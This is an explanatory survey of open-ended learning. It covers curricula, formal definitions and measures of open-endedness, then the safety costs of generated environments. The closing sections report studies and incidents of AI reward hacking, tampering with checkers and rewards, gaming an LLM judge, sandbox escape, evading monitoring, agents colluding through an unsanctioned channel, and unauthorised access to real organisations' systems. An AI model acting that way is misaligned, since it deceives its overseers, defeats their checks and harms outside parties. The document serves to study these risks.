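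An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals are simple relations joined by "and" and "or", such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it". The agent has a first-person view of the world and is given its own goal but not the other players' goals. It earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal is met, for up to 900 steps (two minutes).

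Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and the researchers estimate that one typical form of two-player game has more than 10³⁷ variants. These numbers are a poor measure of how many skills the tasks require. Replacing a purple sphere with a yellow one creates a different game that requires almost the same skills, and the researchers treat colour as having almost no effect on difficulty.

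A population of agents trained together while an algorithm changed the mix of tasks in response to their performance. Each new generation began by learning to imitate the previous one. The finished agent earned some reward on every held-out level that people could solve. It also did well at hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had not played in training.

Earning some reward is an easy test, because a player may meet its goal for a moment and then lose control of the object. But success at unfamiliar games is stronger evidence of generalisation than anything in POET's experiments. The researchers report that adapting the tasks, rather than drawing them uniformly at random, was particularly important, which is evidence that the curriculum itself helped. The final agent also benefited from the population, the repeated generations and extensive training, so its overall performance doesn't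 measure the curriculum's contribution.

Stooke and colleagues also gave the agent another 100 million steps of practice on new tasks, which took about 30 minutes. Its performance rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch for the same time often failed completely. This extra practice is useful if a trained agent already exists, but the comparison doesn't equalize total computation because the first agent had already trained for a long time.

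*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) better isolates the effect of the curriculum. It trains AdA, an agent that tries to improve over repeated trials of an unfamiliar task, and compares uniform task sampling with two automatic curricula, PLR and a simpler method called no-op filtering (a "no-op" is an action that does nothing). The agent learned more efficiently with either curriculum than with uniform sampling, measured by either learning steps or total computation. PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had more trials.

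Counting total computation makes this a fair test of efficiency, but greater efficiency may mean only that the agent learned the same skills sooner. The researchers also used a single random seed for each version, because earlier runs had varied little. In separate experiments, larger models adapted better, so model size mattered as well as curriculum.

### Newer results

Researchers can use independent benchmarks as held-out tests for language models trained on generated tasks. Absolute Zero's models improved far more in mathematics from self-generated coding problems than earlier models had from human-selected ones, though the comparison didn't establish that both used equal computation. Some of the clearest 2026 evidence of a gain on an outside benchmark comes from Jin and colleagues' web applications, but their method changed both the tasks and the feedback, so it's unclear how much the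 generated tasks contributed.

Other experiments test a different part of the system. Dreamer 4 improved by practising in its world model, but people had chosen the tasks. OMNI's agent learned more of Crafter's interesting tasks than an agent trained with learning progress alone, but all of those tasks were in its training set. When DeepMind tested SIMA in Genie 3, the agent could already follow instructions. To measure what generated worlds add, researchers would have to train two copies of such an agent with equal computation, one in generated worlds and one in ordinary games, and test both in games neither had played.

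## Definitions and measures of open-endedness

Calling a system open-ended is a claim that it will keep producing new things. Past novelty doesn't establish this, since a curriculum could produce new capability for a year and then run out of things to teach. The claim also depends on what counts as new, which the working definition used so far, the continued production of things that are new and still learnable, leaves vague. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is no full consensus on them.

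People also use "open-ended" in a different sense, for a task with many acceptable answers, such as writing an essay or building a web application. A system that set the same essay question every day would produce nothing new, even though the task is open-ended in this sense. Conversely, each of POET's courses has a finish line and a pass mark, but POET's designers wanted it to keep inventing courses forever.

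### Unending novelty in artificial life

In artificial life, open-ended evolution usually means the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition that drops the word "adaptive". Under this definition, a system can be open-ended if it can continuously produce new individuals or traits, with no limit set in advance.

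Neither version specifies how different a new thing has to be. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that separates three types of novelty: variation within a model, innovation that changes the model, and changes to the meta-model, the more general framework used to build models. In POET, a higher stump is variation within the model. A moving obstacle would be an innovation, because the table of parameters has no entry for movement. If walkers started building courses for one another, that might be a change to the meta-model. The original POET can produce only variation, however long it runs.

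Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley took another approach and listed conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended:

- Individuals have to pass a minimal criterion before they reproduce.
- New individuals create new ways of passing it.
- Individuals decide for themselves how to interact with their world.
- The way the system represents individuals doesn't cap their complexity.

These are necessary conditions, so a system that meets all four could still stop producing anything new.

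### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, wanted a definition that also covers systems that don't evolve. Theirs involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be mazes, policies or scientific papers, and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer's loss ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

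- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However surprising an artifact is, a more surprising one comes later.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

The invented losses below meet both conditions over the range shown. They rise from left to right (novelty) and fall from top to bottom (learnability).

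| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 50 | Loss on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The observer's choice of loss determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting, so the definition has no separate test of whether the artifact is interesting. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the fonts. The loss must be fixed without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and call the system open-ended.

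Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, open-ended for expert players, who learned from its games but were still beaten by strategies it went on to find. An average player would at some point stop learning from such unusual play. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's games.

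Hughes and colleagues also point out that an open-ended system doesn't need to cover its whole domain. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Growth in useful information

An agent can keep producing new and learnable policies without improving at anything. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) therefore includes improvement in its definition. It uses bandits, the simplest setting in reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and nothing else in the environment changes.

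Their central idea is the bit-equivalent of a reward ρ, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with E[r̄_θ(A)] ≥ ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the chosen action, r̄_θ(A) is its average reward, and I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about θ. Suppose one of eight slot machines always pays 1 and the others never pay. An agent that picks at random needs no information and earns 1/8 on average. To earn 1 every time, it has to know which machine pays, which takes 3 bits.

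Zhu and Van Roy then average the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected rewards over T steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. The eight machines fail this test because none of their rewards is worth more than 3 bits, and any bandit with a finite number of actions fails because it has a similar limit. Even infinitely many machines aren't enough if their average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

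The definition separates useful information from information in general. If a machine's payout is an exact decimal number that never varies, one pull reveals infinitely many digits. But the agent only needs enough digits to tell which machine pays best, and the rest don't help it earn more.

Zhu and Van Roy also constructed a bandit that passes, the insatiable linear bandit. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed, unknown amount to the reward when it is on. These amounts are drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% of the switches increase the reward, and the agent can always find more of them.

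Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, fails here. It draws a plausible value for every switch and turns on those whose drawn value is positive. These include about 16% of the infinitely many switches it has never tried, and each of those lowers its reward by 1 on average. An agent that only considers the first M switches avoids this problem but can't use more than M bits. The version that works considers a limited number of switches and raises the limit over time.

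Of the three approaches, only this one has a proof that a particular environment qualifies. But the proof covers bandits, which have no changing situations, and the designer has to supply the schedule for raising the limit. Zhu and Van Roy leave the extension to richer environments for future work.

### Noise, mazes and the digits of pi

Three simple cases bring out the differences between the definitions: random noise, an endless series of mazes, and the digits of pi.

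| Definition | Random noise | Endless mazes | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unending novelty | Passes if every new pattern counts, fails if novelties must be adaptive | The same, unless the mazes or their solvers adapt | Fails for single digits, since there are only ten; ever-longer strings pass if they needn't be adaptive |
| Novelty and learnability | Fails once the observer has learned the odds | Fails if one fixed recipe makes every maze; can pass if new mazes add rules that build on old ones | Fails digit by digit, whether or not the observer knows a formula for pi |
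| Growth in bit-equivalent | Fails, because no action earns more than any other | Fails if one rule solves every maze | Depends on whether the designer treats the digits as known |

Hughes and colleagues discuss noise using the example of a television. Once an observer has learned the odds in uniform static, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one, so novelty ends. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each change may surprise the observer, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

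Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on what is treated as one artifact. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, and each artifact is the complete record so far. After 100 tosses, an observer will get about 50 entries wrong when predicting the record of 200 tosses and about 100 wrong when predicting the record of 300, so the sequence meets the novelty condition. After 150 tosses, the expected number of errors in the record of 200 falls to 25, so the sequence also meets the learnability condition, although the observer has only memorised coin tosses. Growing strings of pi's digits also meet both conditions for an observer who doesn't know a formula for them. To exclude such cases, the artifact would have to be only what each step adds, but the definition doesn't require this.

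Zhu and Van Roy's definition has a similar weakness, because it ensures that the agent keeps improving but not that what it learns helps with anything else. Suppose a bandit's action is a string of digits and its reward is the number of correct digits before the first mistake. If the designer knows that the correct digits are those of pi, nothing is unknown and every bit-equivalent is zero. If the designer instead treats the digits as unknown and random, each further correct digit requires about 3.3 bits. An agent can find the next digit in at most ten attempts, so its reward and the useful information behind it grow steadily. By a rough calculation, the environment is then open-ended, although the agent only memorises an arbitrary list. The insatiable bandit is much the same, since knowing one switch reveals nothing about the next.

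For the mazes, the bandit definition applies only if a complete strategy, such as following the left-hand wall, counts as a single action. In mazes where wall-following always works, describing it takes a small, fixed amount of information, and an agent that has learned it has nothing useful left to learn.

### Counting traits that survive

Long before these formal definitions, researchers in artificial life tried to measure open-endedness in running systems. Mark Bedau, Emily Snyder and Norman Packard published the best-known method in 1998. As Borg and colleagues describe them, their evolutionary activity statistics track three quantities:

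- Diversity is the number of different traits in the system at a given time.
- New activity is the creation and maintenance of new adaptive traits.
- Mean cumulative activity is the number of traits observed so far, divided by the number present now. (The original version instead adds up how long traits have persisted before dividing.)

Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity always stays positive and at least one of the other two quantities keeps growing without limit.

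Suppose a system has 50 traits now and has had 400 in total, which gives a mean cumulative activity of 8. If it later has 50 traits and has had 800 in total, the mean is 16. Turnover alone would produce this rise, so its significance depends heavily on whether the new traits are adaptive. The usual check is to compare the system with a shadow copy in which survival is random. A trait counts as adaptive only if it persists for longer than chance would explain.

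The statistics also depend on what researchers count as a trait. If every small mutation counts, activity will be high in almost any system. The statistics don't show how novelty arose either, which Borg and colleagues illustrate with an example about fishing. One group might tie a cord to the stone it throws at fish, then join several cords into a net. Another might find several unrelated methods, such as poisoning the water or trapping fish at low tide. The statistics would register new activity in both groups, but only the net depends on earlier inventions. Borg and colleagues still consider activity statistics the best available test of unbounded evolution, though they acknowledge that researchers rarely use them.

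The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, makes such measurements easier to apply to different systems. It first filters out lineages that don't survive for a set period, because many mutants appear only briefly. It then takes four measurements of what remains. Change is the number of surviving types that were absent at the previous check, and novelty is the number that have never appeared before. For complexity, the toolbox measures the most complex survivor, for example by counting the parts of its genome that affect its fitness. Ecology is the diversity of types that coexist.

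Using four scores helps expose some false positives. A system that cycles through the same ten types forever scores well on change but not on novelty. However, harmless mutations can raise the novelty score if they count as new types and survive the filter. The complexity score also requires a way to tell which parts of a design matter, which is feasible for a short program but much harder for a neural network.

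### Distances in a pretrained model

A researcher who doesn't want to define traits by hand can let a neural network decide how different two things are. ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for artificial-life simulations. It takes pictures of a simulation at intervals and passes them through a pretrained image model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The novelty of a picture depends on the most similar earlier one:

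novelty(T) = 1 − max similarity(z_T, z_T′), over all earlier times T′

Here z is a picture's embedding. If a new picture has similarities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 with three earlier pictures, its novelty is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. ASAL averages novelty over a run and searches for simulations with the highest average.

ASAL's measure handles noise fairly well, because an image model will probably embed two frames of static close together even though they differ in almost every pixel. But a slideshow of unrelated photographs would score highly, even though nothing in it builds on what came before. ASAL also can't detect changes that don't show in the images. For example, a POET walker might learn to cross wider gaps while looking much the same.

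*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) objects that neural-network measures are uninterpretable and have no connection to physical theories of life. It instead proposes an explicit formula that compares a system's paths of change over observation windows of different lengths. A formula is easier to inspect than a network but not necessarily a better measure of open-endedness, and the paper leaves a quantitative comparison with the neural measures to later work.

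*OMNI-EPIC* uses embeddings to measure the diversity of its tasks. An OpenAI text model embeds each task's description and code. The researchers take the embeddings from all the systems they are comparing, reduce them to two dimensions and lay a 50-by-50 grid over the result. Cell coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one task.

The full system covered more cells than either the version without an archive or the version without a model of interestingness, and did so on grids of other sizes too. The researchers report p < 0.05, but each system had only three runs. If each run counts as one observation, an exact version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs, so the reported figure probably comes from an approximation. The difference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

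Several things could change cell coverage without changing what an agent has to learn. Describing a task in very different words may move it to another cell. Two tasks that need different skills may share a cell because the reduction to two dimensions discards most of the information in the embeddings. The edges of the grid depend on the most extreme tasks, so one very odd task can stretch the grid and squeeze the rest into fewer cells. Coverage was also measured in runs without any training, where impossible tasks counted as much as useful ones.

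Coverage of a fixed grid cannot measure an unending process, because it cannot exceed the grid's 2,500 cells. It is better suited to comparing systems over the same number of tasks, which is how *OMNI-EPIC* uses it.

### Counting new tasks that agents solve

For Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that involves the agents. If the existing agents can already solve everything a system generates, it has generated no meaningfully new challenge. If nobody can ever solve its tasks, they aren't useful either. ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, counts an environment only if it meets two conditions:

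- When the system creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent from the whole run, including those in the archive.
- The system eventually solves it.

Suppose POET creates ten courses. An archived walker can already cross three of them, and two are far too hard for every walker. POET eventually solves four of the other five, so ANNECS rises by 4. The check against archived agents keeps ANNECS from counting a challenge that earlier walkers could cross but current ones cannot.

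Wang and colleagues plotted ANNECS for both versions of POET, using the median of five runs. The two curves were similar at first. The original POET's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which need more training before they can produce new ones. They say this differs from running out of possible courses, but they don't show the data behind the explanation.

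The researchers took the result to validate ANNECS because it matched their expectation that a limited set of obstacles can't support long-term innovation. The result is some evidence for the measure, since one that kept rising for the original POET, whose stumps and gaps can be combined in only so many ways, would have been suspect. But this is a single comparison between two systems that the researchers already expected to differ in this way. Many other measures would have passed the same test, including a simple count of visibly different landscapes. The comparison also doesn't show that the walkers can do more elsewhere when ANNECS rises.

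ANNECS can count a new task that closely resembles earlier ones, as long as it is hard enough to need some training. *OMNI-EPIC* therefore introduces ANNECS-OMNI, which adds a third condition that a language model must judge the new task interesting compared with the archive of solved tasks. Over five runs with training, the full system scored significantly higher than the same two reduced versions. Its score kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to run it, which they describe as a new high for the field.

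The full system's lead over the version without a model of interestingness is weak evidence that its tasks teach agents more. The researchers made that version by removing the requests for interesting tasks from its instructions and skipping the check that rejects boring ones, then scored it partly on whether a language model found its tasks interesting. Its lower score shows that the requests and the check brought the tasks closer to what the language model judging them prefers.

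### No target is known in advance

An open-ended system has no fixed goal to measure progress against. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could see POET as wandering almost at random through possible problems.

They reply that researchers can compare a system with its own past. ANNECS requires only a record of what earlier walkers could do, not a list of desirable courses. They also point out that POET's walkers learned to cross very jagged ground and to brace for a landing after a long fall, skills that direct training didn't produce. This is a good answer to the charge of randomness, because a random walk through courses wouldn't reliably leave walkers with skills suited to those courses. But it doesn't show that the skills are worth having, which people can judge only after deciding what the agents are for.

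### A finite run cannot show that a process is unbounded

A curve that is still rising when an experiment ends may flatten soon afterwards. Suppose the total a system has produced follows N(t) = K(1 − e^(−t/τ)), a standard curve that approaches a fixed limit K, with τ at 600,000 iterations. By iteration 60,000, the system would have produced about 10% of everything it ever will, and the curve would be only about 5% below a straight line. With five noisy runs, a researcher could easily mistake it for unlimited growth.

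Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET to run out of terrain eventually, but they argue that the obstacle courses impose this limit, not the algorithm, which they call "arguably unbounded". Testing this would require a much richer world. Nasir and colleagues, whose smaller runs slowed much earlier, blamed the walker's fixed network instead.

It is best to claim open-endedness only up to a stated time horizon, because such a claim can be tested and is more useful to someone deciding how long to train. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their conditions up to some horizon. For AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a version of XLand, they put the horizon at about one month of training, after which novelty started to level off because of limits in the task space and the agent's network.

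Biological evolution has the same problem. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* calls it effectively open-ended on geological timescales because the space of possible organisms is so large, but does not claim that it could continue forever. Only a proof, like the one for the insatiable bandit, can establish unboundedness in the strict sense.

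### Novelty depends on the observer

Every measure here requires choosing what to compare, whether traits, pictures, descriptions or scores. PATA-EC avoids describing the terrain, but it still depends on which walkers exist. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* summarises an argument by Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham that a truly open-ended system will eventually move outside any measure defined in advance, so attempts to quantify open-endedness may be trivial. For example, a measure that tracks stump height would not detect moving platforms if a system produced them.

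Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that open-endedness is an ordinary measurable property once the observer is fixed. To find out whether a system is open-ended for people, researchers can test how well people predict its output. Hughes and colleagues suggest building an observer by collecting human judgments, using a language model as judge, or training a model to predict the artifacts as they appear. An observer that keeps learning is also a partial answer to Stepney and Hickinbotham, because its predictions aren't tied to a fixed list of features.

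They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, which would happen if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. But no computer can carry out the full method, and the argument doesn't establish how long agreement would take. A stronger, more practical reply is that researchers can name the observer and report results for that observer, as they would name the population in a medical trial. This makes a result repeatable, though someone may still reasonably object to the choice of observer.

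### Solving more mazes without becoming more capable

Jiang and colleagues raised an objection to measures of novelty that applies even if everyone agrees on what is new. They imagine a process that trains an agent on an endless range of mazes and gradually enlarges the agent's memory. Measured novelty could rise indefinitely, yet the agent would only learn to solve mazes. They see the same problem in measures based on solved tasks, such as ANNECS. The agent may struggle with each new kind of maze before solving it, so each kind would add to the count.

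ANNECS could rise without any improvement on held-out tasks. Suppose a system creates 1,000 mazes of increasing size, each slightly too hard for all the earlier agents but solved after some training. ANNECS would reach 1,000, but on ten held-out tasks, such as carrying objects, opening doors and avoiding opponents, the agent might solve none at either the start or the end of the run.

ANNECS can be defended on the grounds that it was meant to show whether a system keeps generating challenges that its agents can learn to meet, and the maze system does. Hughes and colleagues accept this kind of case, since they call AlphaGo open-ended even though it only plays Go. On this view, open-endedness and generality are separate properties, and it is a mistake to treat a measure of one as a measure of the other. This defence is sound, but it concedes that the count does not measure generality, which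 matters to anyone who wants to use generated environments to train more capable agents.

A measure could also try to capture generality directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining the agent's behaviour on the tasks it discovers with the novelty of those tasks, using a task representation that works across domains. No such representation is generally accepted. ANNECS-OMNI is a step in that direction, because it could use a language model to exclude tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, such as a hundredth maze much like the ninety-ninth. The count would then depend on the model's threshold for treating a task as different.

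### Language models judging language models' tasks

In OMNI-EPIC, Claude 3 Opus proposes tasks and GPT-4o discards those it judges uninteresting. A language model then makes a very similar judgment about the remaining tasks for the ANNECS-OMNI score. If language models share a bias towards certain themes, such as rescue missions or colourful bridges, the generator will propose them, the filter will keep them, and the score will rise. Agreement at all three stages would therefore be weak evidence that people would find the tasks interesting or that agents would learn anything new from them.

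There are two reasonable arguments for using language models to judge tasks. The final judgment compares each task with those already solved, so it may catch repetition that the generator missed because it sees only a few examples. A task also has to be solved before it counts, so the system can't raise its score with attractive descriptions alone. This second safeguard is weakened because a language model also wrote the functions that check whether a task is solved, and people often disagreed with them.

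The comparison with the reduced versions also offers some protection, because a judge that accepts too many tasks as interesting will do so for every version, and the ranking may still be right. But the comparison doesn't help if the judge is biased toward the kind of task that one version was instructed to write. *OMNI-EPIC* also reports plain ANNECS, which leaves out the judgment of interest. A lead on both scores would be more convincing than a lead on ANNECS-OMNI alone, although both rely on the same success functions.

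## Safety costs of generated environments

Measures such as ANNECS count environments that are new and learnable, whether or not anyone wants them. An environment that teaches an agent to fool its grader can meet both criteria, so it would also raise the count. Designers can restrict what a generator produces, but the restrictions may also rule out the surprising stepping stones that made generation attractive.

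### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examine this conflict. Clune and Lehman also helped create POET and OMNI, so the concern comes from researchers who favour the approach. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
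- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agent pursues, if it can itself learn.

Someone who wants an accurate photograph classifier can reward accuracy directly. In open-ended search, the designer chooses incentives hoping they will eventually lead to something useful. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Human desires then diverged from what evolution selected for, as the use of birth control shows.

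The argument that a designer has to give up some creativity to gain control rests on three premises. The first is that the designer sets only the incentives and the starting conditions. The second is that small changes to these can have large effects that nobody can foresee. The third is that narrowing the search enough to make its results predictable also removes discoveries that nobody planned.

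Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how far the last two premises hold. They suggest testing predictability by running a search for a while, continuing it several times from the same point with different random seeds, and measuring how far the runs diverge.

They also give a good counterexample, animal breeding. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. Other interventions went badly, such as the release of cane toads in Australia, which damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem it was meant to solve. The fox breeders chose which captive animals reproduced, but nobody could do that with the toads once they were loose. This suggests that control depends heavily on containment and repeated selection, both of which are easier in a simulator than in the wild.

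A more unusual part of the argument is that agents perhaps should depart from the incentives that shaped them. People, for example, value justice and creativity, which a society devoted only to reproduction would discard. The example is weaker than it looks, because people judge the outcome by human values. An agent that departed from its training incentives might adopt values that suit people much less.

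### Does novelty make a system unsafe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems create risks that existing safety methods alone are unlikely to handle, so researchers must study these risks before large-scale deployment. They focus mainly on agents built on language models and list seven kinds of risk, including misalignment, outcomes that nobody can trace or reproduce, and wasted computation.

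Much of the case rests on unpredictability. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which some later artifact is always harder to predict. A safety check carried out today may therefore not cover what the system produces next month. In their notation, the estimated risk of an artifact A is:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here h(A) is the harm artifact A would do, and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a chosen limit, ε. Even if one artifact meets this limit, a later one can exceed it.

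This is a sound objection to one-time testing, but it doesn't show that nobody can oversee such a system. The novelty condition describes an observer who stops watching at time t, but the learnability condition requires predictions to improve as the observer sees more. The definition therefore supports continuous monitoring, which Sheth and colleagues also recommend. An unpredictable system can also be harmless. Nobody could have foreseen POET's later courses, but its walkers could only cross simulated ground.

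Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent platform whose registry of add-on skills reportedly grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One case of growth outpacing security does not establish a general law. Repairing a faulty checker, for instance, can make training safer and reduce wasted time. The trade-off probably appears once designers have made the easy repairs.

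Sheth and colleagues respond to several opposing views. Some researchers expect cooperation to emerge among agents without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a less constrained one. Others point out that open-ended search can expose weaknesses in AI systems. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but argue that the same search can produce failures nobody has tested for. Still others fear that safety rules would slow useful research, and Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict open-ended development broadly.

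The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, but they also want researchers to work on safety alongside capability. They treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building.

### Faulty checkers reward cheating

A generated environment usually comes with a generated reward and checker, and both can be wrong. The effect of false positives, where the checker passes failed attempts, depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a checker passes 5% of failures at random, no way of failing is rewarded more than another, but if it passes every empty answer, the agent can learn to submit empty answers.

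*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, concludes that whether a policy can exploit a systematic false positive depends on whether the policy can reach its trigger. Even a rarely reached trigger may be enough. An agent that submits an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts will submit about 100 of them in 100,000 attempts, even before the reward makes them more common. In experiments by Li that the review covers, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

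The review also describes experiments by Khalifa in which models could overwrite the program that tested their work. Two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stalled while their measured reward rose. Six other models had first learned from example transcripts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed rather than stalling. Too few models were tested to show that the examples made cheating more common.

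A language model used as a judge can fail too. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code until the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a check on answer style stopped this. The repair was simple because the same judge checked many tasks. OMNI-EPIC has a separate success function for every task, so fixing one does not fix the others.

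Choosing tasks by learnability could make cheating worse. If the checker is sound, the curriculum drops an impossible task because the agent never succeeds. But if the checker has a flaw that the agent exploits half the time, the same task gets the highest possible learnability score, so the agent practices cheating more.

### How far cheating spreads

Reward hacking matters more if it changes how an agent behaves elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that each environment was chosen because models had exploited it during a real training run or reviewers had found that they could.

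The model learned to cheat in training, then behaved much worse in simulated security evaluations. It left its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated outside companies to obtain an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The model never carried out unauthorised attacks before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused them.

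However, the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The experiment used another language model to simulate the results of the model's actions. All 80 environments were exploitable, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm a few exploitable environments would do in an otherwise sound mix.

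Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found much less spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. They trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments that rewarded cheating, without telling the models that any tricks existed. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in some unfamiliar environments. But the training made essentially no difference on tests for sabotage, helping malicious users and similar behaviour. The researchers then added an instruction never to cheat, hoping that disobeying it would lead to wider misbehaviour. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but the wider misbehaviour still didn't appear.

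The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since the models in both behaved well when no reward was apparent. They disagree about how far a model will go to get a reward. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often tried one trick and gave up, whereas Anthropic's model carried out long attacks. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak, and nearly all their environments involved software engineering. For now, it's reasonable to treat hackable environments as a serious risk factor whose effect varies with the model and the training.

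Variety may not prevent cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment to test the agent's work differently across tasks so that no single trick would succeed on all of them, but both models found a trick that did.

### Skills that nobody meant to teach

An environment can also work exactly as written and still teach an agent unwanted behavior. If a generator produces thousands of tasks, nobody will have read most of them. Even reading each task separately might not be enough, because one series could teach an agent to open locked doors and another to avoid being seen, and neither would look alarming by itself.

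In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in environments where some prompts mentioned a reviewer. The model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. It also earned a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company eventually froze changes for about a month and reviewed everything. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. These environments had owners who could test and repair them, but automatically generated tasks would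 normally have no such owners.

Testing the finished agent may not reveal the problem either. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that their model was misaligned, although it took part in every simulated attack based on recent incidents.

### When the boundary with real systems fails

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

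Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, a short time to investigate an attack that lasted several days and involved many agents. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate but used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. A weak boundary and the pursuit of a score therefore both contributed to the incident.

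Anthropic's incidents involved a different fault: the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and in a later assessment it added a fourth, from January. One outside partner had built all four evaluations.

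Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way that allowed them to continue, and were reckless about possible harm. One internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

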